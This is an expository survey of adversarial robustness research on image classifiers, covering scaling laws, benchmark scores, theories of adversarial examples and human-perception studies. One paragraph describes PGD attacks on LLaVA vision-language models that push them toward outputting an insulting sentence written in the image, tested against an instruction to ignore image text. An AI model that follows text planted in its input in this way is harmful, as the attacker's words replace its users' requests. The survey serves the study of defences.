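Mądry's group had already seen in 2017 that a larger network helped. With PGD training, making their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider raised its accuracy on clean images from 79.4% to 87.3% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%.

Much larger gains came from images made by diffusion models. Wu's group trained the same network on different mixtures of real and generated images. With only the real CIFAR-10 training set, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under 40-step PGD. With 90% generated images, drawn from a pool of 50 million, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. Both scores rose by about 17 points, so much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness on this dataset came from a shortage of data.

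Bartoldson's group asked how far this could go. They trained WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. For generated images as good as real ones, their fitted formula for the TRADES loss is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training compute grows with N times D, so doing both takes more than 350 times the compute.

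The predicted loss never falls below 0.48, however large N and D become. A second fit converts loss into accuracy under PGD as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, which limits predicted accuracy to about 90%. They estimated that coming close to this limit would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. That is several hundred million times the compute of their largest run, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond their data. It also applies only to this family of networks and this way of training.

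The formula was useful at ordinary scales. By its estimate, the previous record-holder was too large for its training data. A network less than a third of the size, trained with the same compute, scored 71.6% under AutoAttack, about one percentage point higher. The study's largest model, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training samples, reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

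### What people see in the remaining errors

AutoAttack fooled that model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. GPT-4 and three members of the research team then tried to label the attacked images and marked each answer as low or high confidence. Afterwards, the three people labelled the clean versions.

On average, the people correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. If they would also have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling from the formula. GPT-4 correctly labelled 44% of the 2,629, which gives 85.31% on the same assumption.

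Bartoldson's group counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect turned the image into one of a different animal or vehicle. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

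This is good evidence that part of the missing 26 points comes from a fault in the test. The 90% figure is weaker because it comes from only three people, all from the team. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions, so about three of the ten points they fell short were not due to the attack. The figure also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network and not the people. The close match with the formula's ceiling may be partly luck.

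### Scores since 2024

Amini's group developed MeanSparse (2024), which modifies the internal features of an already trained network. Applied to a network of the same design as Bartoldson's best, it gives the highest CIFAR-10 score in *VanillaBench*, the July 2026 comparison of RobustBench models. Two later results come close to it or pass it:

| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Test |
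|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 20-step PGD |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% | AutoAttack |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% | AutoAttack |
| Wang, 2026 | 91.9% | 76.4% | designer's own attacks |

Wu's model is a vision transformer, a design that had previously done badly in adversarial training on small datasets. Its robust accuracy is 0.3 points lower than MeanSparse's, but its clean accuracy is 2.2 points higher, which makes it the better choice for most uses.

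The highest score, from Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), is the least certain. Wang replaced the last layer of Bartoldson's model with one that compares each image with class averages, computed partly from the other images in the same batch. An image's label can therefore depend on the rest of the batch, which RobustBench's rules don't allow. Wang acknowledges that the design obscures gradients, and attacked it through substitute models and with Square Attack. Bartoldson's original model scored 74.1% under the same attacks, so the claimed gain is 2.3 points, which an independent adaptive attack could easily remove.

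Some researchers have tried spending more computation when the model answers instead of when it trains. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) recounts a test by Zaremba's group in which longer reasoning lowered the success rate of transferred adversarial images against an OpenAI model only from 46% to 39%. McDonald's group suspected that the model needed some robustness to begin with. They tested three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, with no, moderate and heavy adversarial training. Each had to describe a picture while PGD at 16/255 pushed it towards an insulting sentence written in the image. Telling the heavily trained version to ignore text in the picture raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1, which means the attack was much further from success. The same instruction made almost no difference to the moderately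 trained version, and the attack still succeeded on the version with no adversarial training. In a separate test, a reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until the group adversarially trained its image encoder. On this evidence, extra computation when the model answers supplements adversarial training but can't replace it.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but not what an undefended network would achieve. *VanillaBench* makes that comparison for 186 RobustBench models. The gaps below are average losses in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

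| Setting | Models | Gap to same or similar design | Gap to same design only | Gap to best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

Comparing each model with an undefended one of the same design is the fairer way to measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, though only 90 of the models have an exact match. The 17.5-point drop for CIFAR-100 looks too high. It implies an undefended accuracy of 95.34% for the top model, which is the figure the benchmark uses for a similar network on CIFAR-10. Another WideResNet reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so someone probably entered a CIFAR-10 score for CIFAR-100 by mistake. The 14.0-point drop from exact matches is more reliable.

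The paper's figure captions are unreliable too. They give 64% as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the text lists MeanSparse at 75.28%.

### When the defended model does better

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose attackers alter a share q of the inputs. MeanSparse then has an accuracy of 93.6(1 − q) + 75.28q per cent. The best undefended model has 99.5(1 − q), if every attack on it succeeds. The two are equal when

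q = (99.5 − 93.6) / (99.5 − 93.6 + 75.28) = 7.3%.

If attackers alter 1% of inputs, the undefended model wins by 98.5% to 93.4%. At 10%, the defended one wins by 91.8% to 89.6%. The break-even point moves a good deal with the choice of models:

| Defended model | Undefended accuracy | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% (best model) | 7.3% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 96.0% (typical matched design) | 3.1% |
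| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 95.34% (closest design) | 2.3% |
| Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% (best model) | 4.8% |
| MeanSparse, ImageNet | 91.0% (best model) | 16.4% |

Someone choosing a model to deploy should normally use the best undefended model available, since nobody has to keep the same design.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If a mistake on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as one on a clean image, the 7.3% drops to 0.8%. If attackers can't see the weights and fool the undefended model only half the time, the 7.3% instead rises to about 19%, assuming the defended model's score stays the same.

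A stronger attack on the defended model would also raise the break-even share. If a new attack cut MeanSparse's robust accuracy to 45%, the share would rise from 7.3% to 11.6%. If it cut robust accuracy to zero, the undefended model would be the better choice at any rate of attack. Stronger attacks have defeated other defences. In 2018, Kannan's group proposed logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar logits to a clean image and its attacked copy. Wong and colleagues list it among the defences later defeated, citing tests by Engstrom's group.

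## What the attacks show about how networks generalise

Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack, but it doesn't explain why a network that labels 95% of new photographs correctly fails on altered copies that people can't tell from the originals. Researchers have offered several explanations, and the best way to judge them is by their predictions. Transfer attacks are a useful test. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, which would rarely happen if they were accidents of the first network's training.

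### Linear behaviour in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, in which many small changes add up. If so, adversarial examples should fill broad regions, and any perturbation with a large enough component along the gradient should fool the network. Earlier guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity, which would scatter adversarial examples around an image in tiny isolated pockets. To test the linear explanation, the group moved an image of a 4 along its FGSM direction by varying amounts. The logits changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of values.

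A linear function also keeps growing far from the training data, so a nearly linear network should be confident about meaningless images. The group fed 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The RBF network, which responds only near stored patterns, made no errors. But a linear softmax classifier erred on only 59.8%, so something besides linearity must have made the deep network worse.

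"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" suggests that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained for one task all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. The experiment tested adversarial examples made on a maxout network against a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. Picking at random among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%. This is good evidence that the models share something linear, but it leaves many shared mistakes unexplained.

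Making a network less linear does not make it robust, however. The ImageNet network that Kurakin's group trained on one-step examples had a sharply curved loss, but a many-step attack still fooled it easily. A linear classifier with many inputs is not necessarily vulnerable, either. For example, one that tells all-black images from all-white ones by averaging their pixels can't be fooled by any ℓ∞ change below 0.5, however many pixels there are. Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why training produces weights that let those changes alter the prediction.

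### Useful patterns that people can't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that training produces such weights because they help classify ordinary images. They define a feature as any function f that maps an image to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to each image. A useful feature that does not meet this second condition is non-robust.

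Suppose an image has only two values and a label y that is either +1 or -1. The first value averages y, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.1y, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sign of the second value alone gives the right label 97.7% of the time, against 84.1% for the first. If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.2, the second value's accuracy can fall to 2.3%, while the first's falls only to 78.8%. Ordinary training measures error only on unaltered images, so it does not favour the first value.

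To find out whether real images contain such features, the group ran this experiment:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, either at random or by taking the next class in the list, so that every dog gets the target "frog". (The random draw occasionally picks the true class.)
3. Run targeted PGD for 100 steps, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, to make the network give the image its target label.
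4. Relabel the altered image with the target class. A person now sees a dog labelled "frog".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, in the ordinary way.
6. Test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

They repeated it on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, at an ℓ2 limit of 3.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Nine-class ImageNet test accuracy |
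|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The new network had seen almost no correctly labelled pictures, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also worked on clean photographs.

In the random-label version, the network could still learn a little from robust features. For example, if a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1 towards the assigned label, the feature starts out uncorrelated with the random labels and ends with a correlation of 0.1. Gabriel Goh found that this happens to a small extent. The next-class version removes this possible explanation because it labels dog pictures "frog", so a network that relied on visible features would call dogs frogs.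 The new network gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of test images and the correct one to 43.7%. When the group computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed, with 65.5% shifted labels and 5.8% correct ones.

A companion experiment removed the non-robust features. For each training image, the group took another image at random and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations as the first in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the altered image the first image's label, then trained an ordinary network on the new set, with no attacks during training. As a control, they built a second set in the same way, using an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one.

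| Training method and CIFAR-10 images | Clean | ℓ2 0.25 | ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images matched to an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images matched to a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4% to 48% at a perturbation size of 0.25, so the vulnerability must come partly from the data. Adversarial training still achieves much higher robust accuracy, particularly at 0.5.

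This also gives a reason for transfer. If the brittle patterns are in the data, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies to the paper in August 2019. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) was the most damaging to a simple reading of the paper. It describes perturbations built to fool a single network. The attack lowers that network's loss for the target class while also lowering the average loss of ten other networks for the true class, so it favours errors that the other ten don't share. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained network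 and repeated the next-class experiment with them.

| CIFAR-10 attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Trained on the images: correct labels | Trained on the images: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

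Nakkiran's perturbations fool the network they target almost every time but rarely transfer to others, and a network trained on them learns only to associate the visible dogs with their wrong labels. So some adversarial examples exploit flaws in one network, while others, including most of those found by standard PGD, exploit patterns in the data.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original group accepted this. They had not meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature, only that fixing flaws in models won't remove the ones that do. They added that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between useful features and transfer, because perturbations that teach a new network nothing also fail to fool it. Their claim that networks prefer the non-robust features to the visible ones is less convincing. It held in their own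 test at ℓ2 0.5, but in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ test with ordinary PGD the new network gave more shifted labels (40.4%) than correct ones (23.7%). Which features a network prefers seems to depend on the attack.

Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) suggested that the new network might simply be copying the old one, since every training label matches the old network's output. The original group replied that the copying works between networks of different designs, so the new network can't be copying weights, and that a network can pass on useful features only if it has some. Nakkiran's images are the better answer, because their labels also match the old network's output, yet a network trained on them learns almost nothing about the true classes.

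*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the idea that non-robust features are useful in general. Li's group tested them in other kinds of learning, including contrastive learning (training a network to recognise two altered copies of one picture as the same), masked-image modelling and diffusion models. The non-robust features were of little use there, although robust features carried over well. Li's group concluded that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that suit one way of training. They also found that networks trained on the "robust" images were largely non-robust under AutoAttack, a harder test than the PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks used in 2019. The 43.7% accuracy on real test images still stands, but these findings weaken the claim that non-robust features are as genuine a part of the data as ears or tails.

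### Ordinary errors, seen from close by

Ford's group offered another explanation in 2019, arguing that if a network makes mistakes on images with random noise, simple geometry implies that it also has adversarial examples.

Take an image with n values and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each. Suppose the network mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, and that its decision boundary near the image is flat. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary can carry a copy across it, and this part has standard deviation σ whatever n is. The boundary must therefore lie at a distance of

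d = σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ)

from the image. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, d is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noise itself has a length of about σ√n, which is 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39 for a 224-pixel colour image. An error lies within 0.23 of the image even though noise 170 times as long causes a mistake only once in a hundred tries.

This result assumes a flat boundary. Without that assumption, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality still guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, because of all the regions that the noise hits 1% of the time, one with a flat edge is furthest from a typical noisy copy. The inequality doesn't guarantee the same for the clean image. If the errors filled everything outside a sphere of radius 39 around it, noise could still hit them 1% of the time, but the nearest error would be 39 away. The calculation also ignores that noisy pixels are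 clipped to the valid range. On trained networks, Ford's group found that the distances PGD needed were close to the flat-boundary prediction, so the assumption seems reasonable in practice.

The same formula gives the certified radius in randomized smoothing, but here it limits how robust a network can be. To keep errors more than 0.5 away from most noisy copies at σ = 0.1, a network must misclassify fewer than about three in ten million of them. The formula also fits the MNIST results of Szegedy's group, whose perturbations did far more damage than stronger random noise. Their average distortion of 0.065 per pixel is an ℓ2 length of 1.8. A flat boundary at that distance is 18 standard deviations away for noise with σ = 0.1, so the noise would practically never reach it.

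Gilmer's group had studied a cleaner case in 2018. They trained networks to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. They proved that if a network mislabels even a tiny share of the inner sphere, the average point on that sphere is close to an error. If it mislabels one point in a million, the average distance to an error is at most about 0.21, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. The networks they trained came near this limit. High dimension therefore makes even small error rates dangerous, but it doesn't make errors unavoidable, since a network could classify every point correctly by comparing its distance from the centre with 1.15.

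Ilyas and colleagues object that people have trained reasonably robust networks on standard datasets, so any limits imposed by high dimension can't fully explain adversarial examples. They also object that linking adversarial examples to errors on noisy images doesn't explain what causes those errors. The geometry also does little to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because it gives the distance to an error but not its direction, and two networks could have equally near errors in unrelated directions.

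### Too few examples

Schmidt's group showed in 2018 that a classifier may need much more data to be robust than to be accurate. In their model, each class is a cloud of Gaussian noise around a central point. One example can be enough to classify unperturbed inputs with high accuracy, but a robust classifier may need a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input dimensions.

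Suppose each of an image's 3,072 values averages +1 or −1, in a fixed pattern for one class and the opposite pattern for the other, with a standard deviation of 3. A learner with one labelled example can use that example's values as the weights of a linear classifier. This classifier is right almost every time, because the noise in its weights mostly cancels when it adds up the values of a new image. An ℓ∞ attack that changes each value by up to 0.5 can make the effects of the noise add up instead, and accuracy drops to about 6%. If the learner averages ten examples, the noise in the weights shrinks and accuracy under the same attack is close to 100%.

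The large gains from generated training images on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation well, but it doesn't account for transfer. In the example, a second learner trained on a different single data point gets independent noise in its weights. A perturbation made for the first learner lowers the second one's average score only from 3,072 to about 2,670, far too little to matter. Real perturbations do transfer between networks trained on separate data, so the networks must share something besides a shortage of data. Ilyas and colleagues add that if adversarial examples came only from such a shortage, a network shouldn't be able to learn the true classes from them. They see the need for more data as a consequence of their own explanation, since a robust network has to ignore some of the information in each image.

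### When accuracy and robustness conflict

In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues described a classification task in which accuracy and robustness conflict however much data is available. One value in each input equals the label y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the many other values has mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With 3,072 of these weaker values and η = 3/√3,072 ≈ 0.054, the sign of their average matches the label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by 2η, about 0.11, can shift the mean from ηy to −ηy, which reduces accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the first value is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

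No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. A classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19δ here, so one with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. After the attack, an input whose strong value is right looks exactly like a clean input from the other class whose strong value is wrong. The classifier must give both inputs the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

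This argument depends on the strong value being wrong 5% of the time. If it were always right, a classifier could use it alone without losing accuracy. In clear photographs, the visible evidence is probably right much more than 95% of the time, given how well people recognise what they show.

The conflict between accuracy and robustness may also affect only some features. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, analysed linear classifiers on data with several blocks of features, each with its own variance, importance for the label and exposure to attack. Their formulas are exact in the limit where the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow in proportion. In this model, protecting some directions reduces accuracy, but others can be protected without any loss. Ilyas and colleagues give a similar example, in which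 a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but ordinary training produces an accurate, fragile one. The accuracy that today's robust networks lose is therefore poor evidence that the conflict is unavoidable.

### Features that share dimensions

The newest explanation comes from research on the internal workings of networks. A layer with d dimensions can represent more than d features if it stores them in directions that aren't at right angles, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most images, but it also causes interference, where activating one feature slightly activates others. Elhage's group suggested in 2022 that attackers could exploit this interference.

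Suppose a network must name the largest of an input's four entries but has only two hidden dimensions. It can store entries 1 and 3 as opposite directions along one axis, and entries 2 and 4 as opposite directions along the other. Its score for class 1 is then x₁ − x₃, and its score for class 2 is x₂ − x₄. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), these scores are 0.4 and 0.1, and the network correctly answers 1. An attacker who changes each entry by 0.08 can produce (0.42, 0.28, 0.18, 0.02). The first entry is still clearly the largest, but the scores are now 0.24 and 0.26, so the network answers 2. Half of the shift in the gap between the scores came from entries 3 and 4, which are irrelevant to whether entry 1 is larger than entry 2. With four hidden dimensions, the network could score each entry separately, and its answer would change only if a different entry became the largest.

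Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small linear networks on classification tasks. They derived the best ℓ2 attack from the directions in which the networks stored features, and the perturbations PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with that attack. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

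The most specific explanation of why attacks transfer between networks is that correlations in the training data lead networks to arrange their features in similar ways. Networks learn to keep features that often occur together from interfering, which restricts the possible arrangements. An experiment tested this by changing the correlations in the training data. With uncorrelated inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of correlation linked all the inputs, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. Rotating the whole arrangement does not affect transfer, because the best attack depends only on the angles between features.

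The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. The group trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output and used the output weights to predict how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions is extreme, and it cut clean accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. But strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. As it reduced the number of dimensions the network actually used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These correlations show that attacks follow the interference, but they don't show how much of the network's vulnerability it causes.

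Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped markedly where the networks stored features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as how many are stored. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

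They couldn't control superposition in a real image classifier, so they compared ImageNet networks with different amounts of adversarial training. For each one they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of active features. The autoencoders did better on the more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. This measure is indirect, because a layer that uses fewer dimensions should also be easier to rebuild, and in Stevinson's experiments using fewer dimensions went with more interference, not less. The paper also calls the classifier a ResNet18 but gives layer widths that belong to a ResNet-50. More directly, PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. FGSM raised it only to 128, so it doesn't seem to need many extra features there to work.

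### What robust networks learn instead

If adversarial training discourages fragile patterns, the patterns that remain should make more sense to people, and Tsipras's group found that they do. An ordinary network's input gradient looks like noise, while a robust network's tends to follow the edges and shapes of the object. Large perturbations computed on a robust network can make an image look like the target class to people as well as to the network.

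The two-value example from earlier shows how this can happen. The most accurate linear classifier weights the second value 40 times as heavily as the first. Its accuracy is 98.7% on clean inputs but 9% under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.2. A classifier that weights the second value only twice as heavily has 88% clean accuracy and 77% under the same attack. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weights. For the most accurate classifier, the gradient is at 83 degrees to the line joining the two class averages, so following it hardly makes an input look like the other class. For the more robust classifier, the angle is 58 degrees, so the gradient points more directly towards the other class.

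Robust networks are also better starting points for some other tasks. In 2020, Salman's group found that robust networks trained on ImageNet often did better than ordinary ones when adapted to a new dataset, a process called transfer learning, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. In style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, a robust ResNet works but an ordinary one fails. Engstrom and colleagues found that VGG and AlexNet, two older networks known to be good at style transfer, have early layers almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet.

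In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) reversed the gradient steps of adversarial training so that a face-recognition network would rely more on non-robust features. Attempts to reconstruct recognisable faces from the network then succeeded 6.5% of the time instead of 84%. The network stayed accurate but became easier to fool. This supports the view that a network can classify well using patterns that mean little to people, and it suggests that robust networks may reveal more about their training images.

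### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations can be true together because they concern different aspects of the problem. Near-linear behaviour lets small changes add up, and networks learn to be sensitive to fragile patterns in the data because those patterns help them classify images. A shortage of examples makes it harder to learn which patterns are safe to use, and superposition affects how the network stores them.

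The stronger claims do conflict. Superposition can't be the only cause, because the fragile linear classifiers in the models of Schmidt and Tsipras have no hidden layer in which to store features. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. After one pass through the data, the network had found a simple robust solution. By the time it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel changed its prediction on almost every test image. The data contained no fragile patterns to learn, so fitting the wrong labels must have made the network fragile.

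A subtler disagreement concerns what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the data and the permitted perturbations, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its directions. Settling this would require changing the amount of superposition in a full-sized image classifier without changing its data or accuracy, and neither superposition paper has a way to do that. Nobody has yet measured how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability comes from each cause.

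## Judging whether a norm ball matches what people see as the same image

Robust accuracy counts any change in a network's label inside the norm ball as an error, which assumes that the image still shows the same thing. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, separate this assumption into two conditions. A small distance is sufficient for similarity if every image in the ball looks like the original, and necessary if every image that looks like the original is in the ball. Both conditions fail, though how badly the first fails depends on the radius.

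### Images that look alike but are far apart

If a 32 × 32 colour image is black on the left and white on the right, most people would not notice the edge moving one pixel to the left. But the move turns a column of 32 pixels from black to white, which changes 96 values by 1. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, about 32 times the usual radius of 8/255. The ℓ2 distance is √96, about 9.8, which is nearly 20 times the usual 0.5.

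The same is true of photographs. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 images that a network misclassified after a small shift and rotation, a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the distance from the original was at least 15.8 in ℓ2 and 0.87 in ℓ∞. A norm-bounded attack can't produce such images, and defences built for norm balls fail against them.

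### Different pictures inside the ball

Two changes of equal size can also look very different. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.108, about 28 levels out of 255, gives an ℓ2 distance of 6 and leaves every object recognisable. Turning 12 black pixels white gives the same distance, but a 3 × 4 block of them could cover an animal's face in such a small image. In 2004 Wang, Bovik and colleagues published a method for finding images at a fixed ℓ2 distance from an original with the highest or lowest structural similarity (SSIM) to it. SSIM is a score from −1 to 1 that tends to agree with human judgements of image quality.

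Sharif and colleagues used this method to test whether distances common in attack papers preserve an image's meaning. They showed each of 399 people 25 images from one of three groups: originals, copies altered to fool a network, and copies altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. Participants chose one of ten labels for each image. Nobody saw both an original and its altered copy, so people judged each image on its own. For MNIST, a member of the team edited the third group by hand. For CIFAR-10, the attack was designed to produce images with high SSIM in the second group and low SSIM in the third.

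| Images and size of change | Originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0 of 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are people's average accuracy. People who saw the hand-edited digits were almost as confident as those who saw the originals, so they weren't guessing at illegible shapes.

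The CIFAR-10 experiments used an ℓ2 distance of 6 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, which are 12 times and about three times the usual limits, so they don't show that today's standard radii are unsuitable. Sharif's group took the 0.1 from Goodfellow and colleagues, whose preprocessed images were on a wider scale, so the same 0.1 was a smaller relative change and the original attack was weaker. Sharif's group acknowledges that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people.

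### Digits that change while the network's answer doesn't

On MNIST, the standard ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 is too large. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed this with invariance-based adversarial examples, which change what the picture shows but not the network's label, the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples.

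To make each example, the researchers took a test digit and searched slightly shifted or rotated training images from other classes for the closest match. They then changed the digit towards that match within the permitted limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an example counted as a success if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

With an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3, the automatic method changed the label people gave to 21 of 100 digits, and hand editing changed it for 26% of the digits edited that way. With a bound of 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. An ℓ0 version of the attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, changing about 26 pixels on average. All 40 people had agreed on the labels of 98 of 100 unmodified digits, so ambiguous handwriting can't explain the changes.

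The team then compared several networks' answers on the successful ℓ∞ examples with the new labels people had given those images. Binary-ABS is a defence that compares each image with learned models of the ten digits.

| Network | Agreement with people, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement with people, ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% |
| PGD training at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% |

Each percentage is based on a small number of images, and the undefended network's labels also differed from people's on many of them. The PGD-trained network was never claimed to be robust at 0.4, so its 16% does not contradict a robustness claim. But Binary-ABS had a reported robust accuracy of 60% at 0.4, and its stability on these images mostly produced wrong answers.

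A certificate has the same weakness, because a valid proof can guarantee that the label stays constant in a region where the right answer changes. One network was proven to label at least 87% of MNIST test images correctly throughout the ball of radius 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof would suggest, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, its label matched people's 12% of the time.

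The certified network that Croce and Hein tested at 0.3 provably keeps the correct original label throughout the ball for at least 93.32% of test images. If people would give a different label somewhere in the ball for 21% of images, then at least 14% of images must fall in both groups. For each of those, the network must mislabel some image in the ball. The 14% is a rough estimate because the 21% comes from only 100 digits.

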